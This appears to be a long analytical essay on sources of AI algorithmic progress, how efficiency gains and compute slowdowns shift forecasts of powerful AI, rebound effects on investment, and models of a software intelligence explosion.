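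Byrnes checked this account against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data, which multiply to 600. But he chose most of those numbers to fit, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

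Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), goes further and argues that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training text included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also cites the revenue of the data sellers Scale AI and Surge AI, which was around $1 billion each and came mostly from large AI labs, as far as he could tell. He admits that he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes testing his claim by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

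Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment much like this. They chose a published model recipe and a public text dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, included optimisers and other training choices as well as architecture. The datasets ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0× gain and newer recipes gave 3.7×.

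Multiplying these figures also overstates the joint effect. The product is about 44×, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years.

The result supports Millidge, with two large reservations. First, it may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study which found that data filtering helps at low compute and becomes harmful at high compute. Second, a coding test might have ranked the collections differently. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and computer code, did worse than the older Reddit-linked pages, probably because the benchmarks mostly use ordinary English prose.

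Architecture accounts for more of the gain in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), asked Anthropic's Claude to assign each record to the category that best described it, then spot-checked the results. Architecture contributed the most of any category. It covers changes such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, but not a replacement for the transformer.

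Gundlach estimates that the speedrun's progress since GPT-2 has been about 1.6× a year, or roughly 30× in all. For 2019 to 2023 this rate implies a gain of 6.8×, while he had predicted only 2.85× from his earlier experiments. Overfitting may explain part of the difference, since contestants tune everything for one small model and one target. The contest's founder says some of their tricks are unlikely to scale. The earlier experiments may also have missed useful inventions. Every contestant uses the same data, so the speedrun doesn't show how gains from architecture compare with gains from data.

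In the speedrun, engineering changes, which make the same operations run faster or more cheaply, have contributed only about 1.1× since 2024, but the starting code was already highly optimised. For 2019 to 2024, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model with that of Karpathy's later copy. After he adjusted for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, a factor of about 2 remained, though he warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

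Byrnes points out that engineering gains of this kind have a ceiling, because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. He thinks they also lead to double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, the share of chip capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the lab counts this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain on top of the extra chips, it has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put algorithmic progress at about 4× a year. The more important effect of engineering may be to make very large training runs possible, which measures of efficiency at a fixed small scale cannot show.

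Much of the disagreement about architecture and data comes from the choice of measure and starting date. Gundlach and colleagues start with the LSTM and measure loss on one fixed dataset, so the transformer accounts for most of the gain they find and better training data for very little. Patel and Han start after the transformer and use benchmark scores, which rise when the training text resembles the questions. Estimates of the gain from model changes since about 2018 range from under 3× to about 30×, all much smaller than the transformer's extrapolated 352×.

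Neither explanation seems complete. Ho's best guess for all software progress is 10× a year, which would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, even though their designs are not that different. Ho thinks that data and scale dependence both matter but is not convinced that they add up to the measured rates. Some studies that found very fast progress had tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on the outputs of stronger models, which counts against a purely data-based explanation.

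All of these experiments also leave out post-training, which has driven much of the recent progress. Forethought expects the gain from reinforcement learning for reasoning to depend on scale, because a model must solve a problem at least some of the time before training can reinforce the solution. Nobody has yet measured how that gain changes with compute.

### Mixture-of-experts and later designs

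Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain of about 2×, based on earlier studies, some of which found smaller gains. Newer work suggests a larger gain that grows with compute. Ant Group's Ling team trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage*, comparing dense and mixture-of-experts designs at 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, their fitted formula implies a gain of about 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP, rising by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, to just over 7 at 10²² FLOP.

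The team then tested the formula on a larger model with 0.85 billion active parameters and 17.5 billion in total. After training on the same trillion tokens, it had a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which used over seven times as much compute. This is better evidence than an extrapolation alone, but it comes from a developer of mixture-of-experts models and covers only one larger scale.

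Forethought cites another study that put the gain at 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, more than four times the figure from the Ling team's formula. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, so there is better evidence that it grows than for how large it is. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution, because under some conditions extra experts mainly lower the loss curve without making it steeper. If the gain does keep growing, Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown understates the contribution of architecture after 2017.

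The best comparison for hybrids that mix attention with recurrent layers is much larger than most such experiments. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and compared it with Olmo 3, an earlier transformer of nearly the same size from the same institute. In three-quarters of its layers, the hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state, where Olmo 3 uses attention over nearby tokens.

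The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. Since both models use about the same compute per token, the hybrid was about 1.5× and 2× as compute-efficient on these measures. At the end of pre-training, it scored higher on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). After further training on selected data, it led in all the main categories, though not on every individual test. On a test of texts 64,000 tokens long, it scored 76.9 against 70.9 when both models used the same method to adapt to long texts.

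The developers ran this test themselves, and a few training settings differed between the two models, but it is still a much cleaner comparison than one between models from different companies. Merrill and colleagues also report that hybrids scale more efficiently than transformers in smaller, fully controlled runs, and they give a theoretical argument for why they should. A gain of 1.5× to 2× at one large scale is useful, but it does not show that the advantage will keep growing as the transformer's did over the LSTM.

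Evidence is mixed on whether linear attention, which replaces the comparison of every pair of tokens with a running summary, scales better than ordinary attention. *Every Attention Matters* (2025), by the developers of the Ring-linear models, claims that hybrids of the two reach a lower loss than ordinary attention across the fitted scaling curves, and that seven linear layers for each ordinary one works well at high compute budgets. However, *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that linear and ordinary attention follow similar scaling curves in models trained on images with captions. If so, linear attention saves computation on long inputs but does not change the slope of the curve. Those models were small, and the result may not carry over to language.

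Sparse attention is harder to place on the same scale. DeepSeek's estimate for V4 is of how efficiently the model runs on very long texts, relative to a predecessor that differs in other ways too, so it doesn't show how much training compute sparse attention saves at equal quality. Diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once and refine them over several passes, depart more radically from the transformers tested in these experiments. None of the gains above applies to them, and the speedrun's architecture category explicitly excludes switching to diffusion.

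## Do efficiency gains bring powerful AI closer, or can they delay it?

If compute and software keep growing at their recent pace, an architecture that halves the training compute for a fixed capability brings powerful AI forward by about three months. If the supply of compute stopped growing, the same gain would bring it forward by more than twice as much. Both estimates come from a short formula that ignores how the gain affects investment and research. Those indirect effects can add to this speedup or reduce it, and a large enough fall in investment could delay powerful AI overall.

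### From a gain to months

Suppose a milestone, such as an AI that can do all AI research, needs a fixed amount of effective compute. Suppose also that the effective compute of the largest training run grows g-fold a year. If the milestone needs K times as much as the largest run has today, it arrives in ln K / ln g years. A one-off compute-equivalent gain of m shrinks the remaining distance from K to K/m, so the milestone arrives earlier by

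12 × ln m / ln g months.

With physical compute growing 4× a year and software improving 3× a year, g is 12. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure of 11.25 by multiplying annual growth of 1.5× in compute per dollar, 2.5× in investment and 3× in algorithmic efficiency. The table applies the formula to these and other growth rates.

| What grows each year | g | Value of a 2× gain | Value of a 10× gain |
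|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4×, software 10× | 40 | 2.3 months | 7.5 months |
| Compute 4×, software 3× | 12 | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| Spending flat, chips 1.5×, software 3× | 4.5 | 5.5 months | 18 months |
| Compute flat, software 3× | 3 | 7.6 months | 25 months |

An efficiency gain saves less time when the field is moving fast, because the field would soon have made the same progress anyway. The time saved doesn't depend on K, the distance to the milestone, so a 2× gain saves 3.3 months whether the milestone is two years away or ten.

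At g = 12, the 1.5× to 2× gain that Merrill and colleagues measured for their hybrid corresponds to two to three months. The 7× gain that the Ling team's formula gives for a sparse mixture-of-experts model corresponds to about nine months, and even the transformer's extrapolated 352× advantage over the LSTM comes to only 28 months. If a gain grows with scale, the calculation should use the gain at the size of the milestone's own training run, which nobody has measured for any architecture.

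### A faster trend, and gains already in it

Unlike a one-off gain, a lasting rise in the rate of progress saves more time the further away a milestone is. Over a long enough wait, even a small rise in the rate therefore saves more time than a large one-off gain. If better research methods raise software progress from 3× to 4× a year, for example, g goes from 12 to 16 and the wait for every milestone shrinks by about 10%. That saves three and a half months for a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and seven months for one that needs 1,000,000 times today's.

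Most new architectures, though, are part of the existing rate of software improvement and don't raise it. A forecaster who assumes that software improves 3× a year already expects a 2× gain every seven or eight months, and some of those gains will come from new architectures. When a lab announces one, the forecaster should move the date only to the extent that the gain was larger or came sooner than the trend implied. Moving it by the full 3.3 months counts the gain twice.

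*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives a reason to treat efficiency gains as part of the trend. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a lab with a fixed yearly budget of energy and hardware would soon stop making much progress without better chips, algorithms and systems. Lu combines a scaling law with an efficiency that doubles at a steady rate. With a scaling exponent of 0.063 and no efficiency gains, ten years of constant spending would cut the reducible part of the loss by 14%. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, a rate that earlier researchers estimated for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, the cut would be 31%. Lu's point is that scaling needs these doublings, which also means that any forecast based on past scaling already includes them.

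Similarly, if one lab finds a design this year that another lab would have found next year, effective compute is higher for a year and then returns to the path it would have followed. A milestone three years away arrives on the same date it would have otherwise, unless the temporary increase changed investment or research.

### If the supply of compute slows

The value of a gain depends heavily on g, and compute may not keep growing 4× a year. Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* (2025) forecasts slower growth because larger projects take longer to get from planning to a deployed model. A lab can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a data centre for a few billion dollars takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which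 take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

Longer lead times matter because investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They prefer to pay for one step and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, so longer lead times delay every decision. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with the longer lead times Epoch AI expected it around 2035. On the same reasoning, a 10× gain in efficiency would let a lab reach a given effective compute with a cluster a tenth as large, saving about a year of lead time.

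Epoch AI acknowledged that lead times might grow more slowly than this. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. A lab can also keep its training runs growing for a year or two by moving compute from other uses.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast how a compute slowdown would affect AI capabilities. They measured capabilities by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

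Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier for better software, so A × C is effective compute. In the second equation, software improves faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, E. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If a lab expands training and experiment compute together, the growth rates of its software and its time horizon are therefore both proportional to the growth rate of its compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

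The proportional result holds only if F is a power law. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ mainly in compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long. The evidence is thin because it comes from two families, Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the curve seems to flatten a little at the top.

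Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by a news outlet in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. A model with a one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the one-month milestone is delayed by seven years. Milestones for longer tasks and higher success rates are delayed more because they are further off, so more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slowdown. When the researchers let the curve flatten, having seen signs of this in their data, the delay for even a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

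The dates are illustrative, since they depend on one company's plans in 2025 and on a doubling time of seven months. METR's later measurements put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The proportional link between compute and capability is more durable, but it depends on the main model's contestable assumption that only experiments limit software progress, so that more researchers, human or artificial, would not help. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. This version still leaves out AI systems that speed up research on fixed hardware. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

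### How much of the growth is software?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used the same data to estimate how much of the past growth in the time horizon came from software and how much from compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software progress was about 3.5× a year, while training compute grew 4.5× a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 1.27 and 1.50, so the software share is 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50), or 46%. The uncertainty in the software estimate gives a range of 31% to 71% for this share, and Tadepalli got 52% and 40% from two other sets of estimates.

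*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found a similar result for professional work. It measured how much faster people completed consulting, data analysis and management tasks with newer models, and attributed 56% of the time saved to more training compute and 44% to everything else, including what users had learned about working with AI. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* assumes an even split.

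In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute stopped growing, progress would eventually slow towards zero, because software gains need growing experiments. Capabilities would therefore not keep improving at 46% of their old pace, which would mean the time horizon doubling about every 285 days instead of every 131. The 46% describes how the compute and software trends added up while both were rising, so it can't be used to predict whether software progress would continue without compute growth.

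Some evidence suggests that software progress would slow too. Josephson and his colleagues reviewed past inventions and found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gains that depend on scale would also stop rising if training runs stopped growing. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks automated researchers might find ways around a compute shortage, and he considers the evidence that compute is a bottleneck shaky.

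The last row of the table above therefore assumes, optimistically, that software keeps improving 3× a year on a fixed stock of chips. If flat compute slowed software progress to 1.5× a year, a 10× gain would equal 5.7 years of software progress. A single architecture could then matter a great deal, but researchers would also have fewer chips for finding it and proving that it works.

### What a full forecasting model adds

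The short formula treats g as constant and takes the milestone's compute requirement as given. Forecasters who build larger models try to estimate both.

An influential example is the model Tom Davidson published in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson guessed that an AI able to perform all tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to perform 20% of them, then simulated how long the largest training run would take to grow that much. If it grew 12-fold every year, it would take 3.7 years. His median was shorter, at three years, because investment rises and AI speeds up research during the simulation.

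Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model with newer data moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Changing the assumed starting point and growth rate of effective compute therefore moved the forecast by roughly ten years, though hardware and software both contributed.

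*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the group's own model, also uses effective compute but sets the requirement differently. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the point where an AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, and takes the effective compute needed to reach that point as the requirement. In the simulation, the trend slows if compute, staff or data grow more slowly, and speeds up when AI helps with AI research. The user can also choose whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier. In most simulations, more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence comes from software.

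The model has no separate term for data. It assumes data improves in step with algorithms, which is a strong assumption if data has driven much of the progress. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit. He moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly for that reason and partly to allow for unknown mistakes.

These adjustments move timelines far more than any one architecture does. The AI Futures Project's median for full automation of coding moved three to five years later between its April and December 2025 models, mostly because the team changed how it modelled research automation, whereas a 2× efficiency gain moves timelines by a few months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses a simplified model, lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as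 one of two key uncertainties behind timelines. Its simulations put the total software gain by 2035 anywhere between a thousandfold and a hundred-millionfold.

### Three ways a gain could cause delay

So far, every efficiency gain has either brought powerful AI closer or had no effect on when it arrives. A gain can delay powerful AI only if it slows other progress toward it by more than the gain itself contributes.

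A burst of discoveries now might leave fewer easy ideas to find later. As Tadepalli notes, researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and the Chinchilla correction.

In Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, the lead from a windfall shrinks over time. With β = 1 for simplicity, a windfall adds a fixed amount to A. Suppose A would otherwise grow 3.5× a year, and a sudden doubling lifts it from 1 to 2. After a year A is 4.5 instead of 3.5, a lead of 1.29×, and after two years it is 13.25 instead of 12.25, a lead of 1.08×. For a milestone two years away, the doubling saves less than two weeks. The lead never turns negative, so in this model using up easy ideas early cannot delay anything. If the model is right, the short formula overstates the value of an ordinary gain. A new architecture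 that opens up further improvements, as the transformer did, does not fit this equation well and could keep or extend its lead.

Cheap methods could also draw effort away from the frontier. If a small model on a phone is good enough for most customers, a lab may put its best people and much of its compute into small models. By the formula, a lab that permanently gives up half of its frontier training compute faces a one-time delay of 3.3 months. Losing researchers does more damage if it slows discovery. A fall in software progress from 3× to 2× a year would delay a milestone 1,000 times away by about six and a half months.

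Developers often distil small models from large ones, which limits how much a shift towards small models can delay powerful AI. A developer who wants a better small model next year has a reason to want a new large one too. And if one lab cuts back on frontier work, that delays the frontier only if its rivals cut back as well.

The third and most serious possibility is a collapse in investment. Wall Street Journal columnist Andy Kessler made the case in a 2026 piece carried by the Hindustan Times. Leading labs pay for data centres out of revenue and borrowing, and both depend on what customers will pay. Kessler reported that OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 to $2 per million input tokens for some models, while comparable Chinese models with freely downloadable parameters cost 6 to 12 cents. He put American labs' market share at 30%, down from 70% a year earlier.

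Customers who run a model on their own machine pay for hardware and electricity instead of paying per token. Kessler cites Stanford researchers who found that a small local model could correctly answer 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. A startup also compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to under 6 gigabytes, small enough for a high-end phone.

If prices fall by 90%, customers must buy ten times as much for revenue to stay level. Kessler cites Global Crossing, a heavily indebted network company that failed while internet traffic was growing, because prices fell faster than traffic rose. He expects something similar for AI, with cancelled data centres and defaults on debt, but says he cannot tell when.

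How much delay would that cause? Suppose a 10× efficiency gain ended the growth of spending at once and for good, while chips kept improving 1.5× a year and software 3×. Effective compute would jump tenfold and then grow 4.5× a year instead of 11.25×. The gain and the slowdown cancel out for a milestone at distance K when

ln K × (1/ln 4.5 − 1/ln 11.25) = ln 10 / ln 4.5,

which gives a K of about 440, or two and a half years away on the old trend. Anything nearer would still arrive early. A milestone a million times away would take 7.7 years instead of 5.7. With a gain of only 2×, the break-even point is just nine months away.

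So an efficiency gain can delay powerful AI, provided the milestone is some years off and the fall in investment lasts. A short crash would delay it much less, because creditors would take over the data centres of bankrupt companies and the chips would still work. The calculation also makes the delay look longer by attributing the whole slowdown to the efficiency gain, when lead times might have slowed spending anyway.

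Kessler has weaker evidence that such a collapse is likely. He concedes that the American labs are all still growing and that current demand is very strong. Answering a single question correctly is also much easier than completing a day's work as an agent, so the local model's score is weak evidence that it could serve the customers who bring in the most money. Low prices don't necessarily hurt a lab either, because its profit margin stays the same if its costs fall as fast as its prices. The danger is greatest when rivals copy a capability and undercut the developer before it has recovered its training costs. Emberson and Roodman's finding that prices fall fastest just after a capability appears suggests that developers have little time to recover them.

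### The rebound effect

The main reply to the investment argument is that people use much more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total use of the resource rises as a result.

Investors faced this question in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model, built on the cheaply trained V3, became famous. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value. Many commentators thought that more efficient labs would buy fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it.

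Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*, published in the weeks after the fall, agrees with Nadella's conclusion but not his argument. Most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound is too weak to raise total consumption. Better fuel economy in cars mostly just saves money, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. No economic law determines which pattern AI will follow.

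Whether cheaper AI raises total spending on AI depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Spending rises if demand grows by more than 1% for each 1% fall in price. For example, if demand is proportional to price raised to the power −1.5, a 90% fall in price multiplies use by about 32 and spending by about 3.2. If the power is −0.5, use only roughly triples and spending drops by about two-thirds. In Epoch AI's framing, spending on AI takes a growing share of the economy if AI can easily replace other things companies buy, above all human labour.

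The essay gives two reasons to expect higher spending. First, a more efficient method makes a large training run more attractive because the same money buys a better model. This holds for improvements that still work at the largest scales, as Epoch AI thought DeepSeek's main innovations did, but not for distillation. Second, cheaper AI lets customers afford more and better services. Genewein and colleagues give an example from computer security, where cheap AI may lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it.

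Epoch AI also pointed out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while algorithms rapidly became more efficient. According to its essay, this directly contradicts the idea that efficiency lowers spending. That inference is too strong, because spending also rose as AI products improved and investors expected further improvement. Spending might have risen even faster if algorithms had not become more efficient and labs had needed more chips for every gain. Still, a decade of efficiency gains coincided with an enormous investment boom, which is enough to rule out a simple version of the delay argument.

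Big technology companies' spending plans have also grown since Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Fortune, 2026). Not all of this money goes to AI, and plans can change quickly. Still, anyone who sold Nvidia that January because they expected efficient models to soon shrink demand for data centres was wrong about at least the next two years.

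Older computers show that a rebound in spending can fade. The inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of American GDP in 2000. That share declined after the dot-com boom ended, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market had become saturated, much as a person with one good smartphone gets little from a second.

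AI spending could follow the same path if the models stop improving. Once everyone has a good chatbot, a method that runs it with half the compute would mostly reduce the number of chips in use. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this because it may eventually do most of the work that people do. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on compute could rise a hundredfold before it matched the wage bill. This argument assumes that AI will become a close substitute for workers, which is a large part of what a forecast of powerful AI is meant to establish. The rebound is therefore most reliable when AI is already advancing quickly, and weakest if progress stalls and investors begin to doubt that the next model will pay for itself.

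More spending on compute also does not necessarily speed up progress at the frontier. A lab can use its chips to serve customers, run experiments or train the next model, and if demand for cheap AI services booms, serving customers may take up most of the chips. The revenue can later fund larger training runs, but only if it goes to the labs that train frontier models.

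## Can efficiency gains speed up AI research itself?

A lab can also use its chips to run AI systems that do AI research. If better software halves the compute each system needs, the same chips can run twice as many, and they may find the next efficiency gain sooner. If this feedback is strong enough, AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

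### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so when a training run ends, the lab can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson thought this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for a leading model, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The copies search for better architectures, training methods and data. When they succeed, the lab can run more copies or train a more capable model, so the next round of research has more or better AI researchers.

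Each copy of an AI system might do far less research than a person in the same time. The first systems to match human experts may have to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

Automated AI research depends on inference compute, so DeepSeek's sparse attention could speed it up if automated researchers have to work through long documents and large amounts of code.

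Adding researchers speeds up progress only if discoveries don't get harder too quickly. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. These times add up to eight months, at which point the toy model gives infinite progress, though real progress would run into physical limits first.

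The quantity that separates the two cases is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It plays the same role as the ratio λ/β in Whitfill and colleagues' equation for software progress. One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, which gives

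time for the next doubling / time for this one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

Even the fading case would bring a lot of change. With r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly similar to the recent yearly growth from software and hardware combined. And this improvement would happen when AI could already do AI research by itself.

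### The case for returns above 1

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for less related fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

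They then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better post-training might double r, and so might new capabilities that efficiency measures miss, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for research on a fixed stock of chips, because the historical gains came while researchers had more and more hardware. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene to slow it down.

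The adjustments are judgements, and together they matter more than the data. The image recognition estimate also measures the efficiency of training, while the number of automated researchers depends on the efficiency of running them. Eth and Davidson point out that the two have improved at similar rates in image recognition. In an OpenAI analysis, training efficiency doubled about every 16 months and running efficiency about every 15. That makes it reasonable to substitute one for the other, but the evidence comes from only one field.

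### Tadepalli's two conditions

A single number for returns also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Better work on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency.

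In this model, research needs many kinds of tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. With L human researchers and a share α of tasks automated, research output can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation, since nobody has measured it for AI research. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would then raise research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. At 90% of tasks the limit is about 370-fold. With σ at zero, the limits would be just twofold and tenfold.

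Efficiency gains eventually stop speeding up AI research unless AI also learns to do more of the research tasks. Capability gains alone eventually stop helping too, because the AI workforce doesn't grow and each newly automated task has to share the same fixed compute. A software intelligence explosion requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates each return as a ratio of yearly growth rates, measured in natural logarithms. For efficiency, the sum is

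0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The numerator corresponds to AI becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the denominator to leading labs' staff growing about 2.4-fold each year. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing.

With r so close to 1, the explosion would be very gradual. By the formula above, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the last, and the pace would double only after about 15 doublings, a 40,000-fold improvement. How dramatic this felt would depend mostly on the initial speed. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took three days, even a slowing process, with r at 0.9, would produce about 30 doublings in a year.

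For capability, Tadepalli starts from the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023, which is 1.93 a year, and counts only the 46% of it that came from software. A third number, 1.31, converts a longer horizon into a larger share of research tasks. At this value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The return is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

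The return looks well above 1, but the conversion number of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. The longest takes 18.5 hours, while real research projects take weeks or months. When Tadepalli includes all tasks over one hour, the conversion number falls to 0.52, which would cut the return to about 1.4.

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

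| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because such noisy data cannot support a precise probability. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. The growth of research staff appears in both ratios and cancels when they are compared, so an error in estimating it would not change which is lower.

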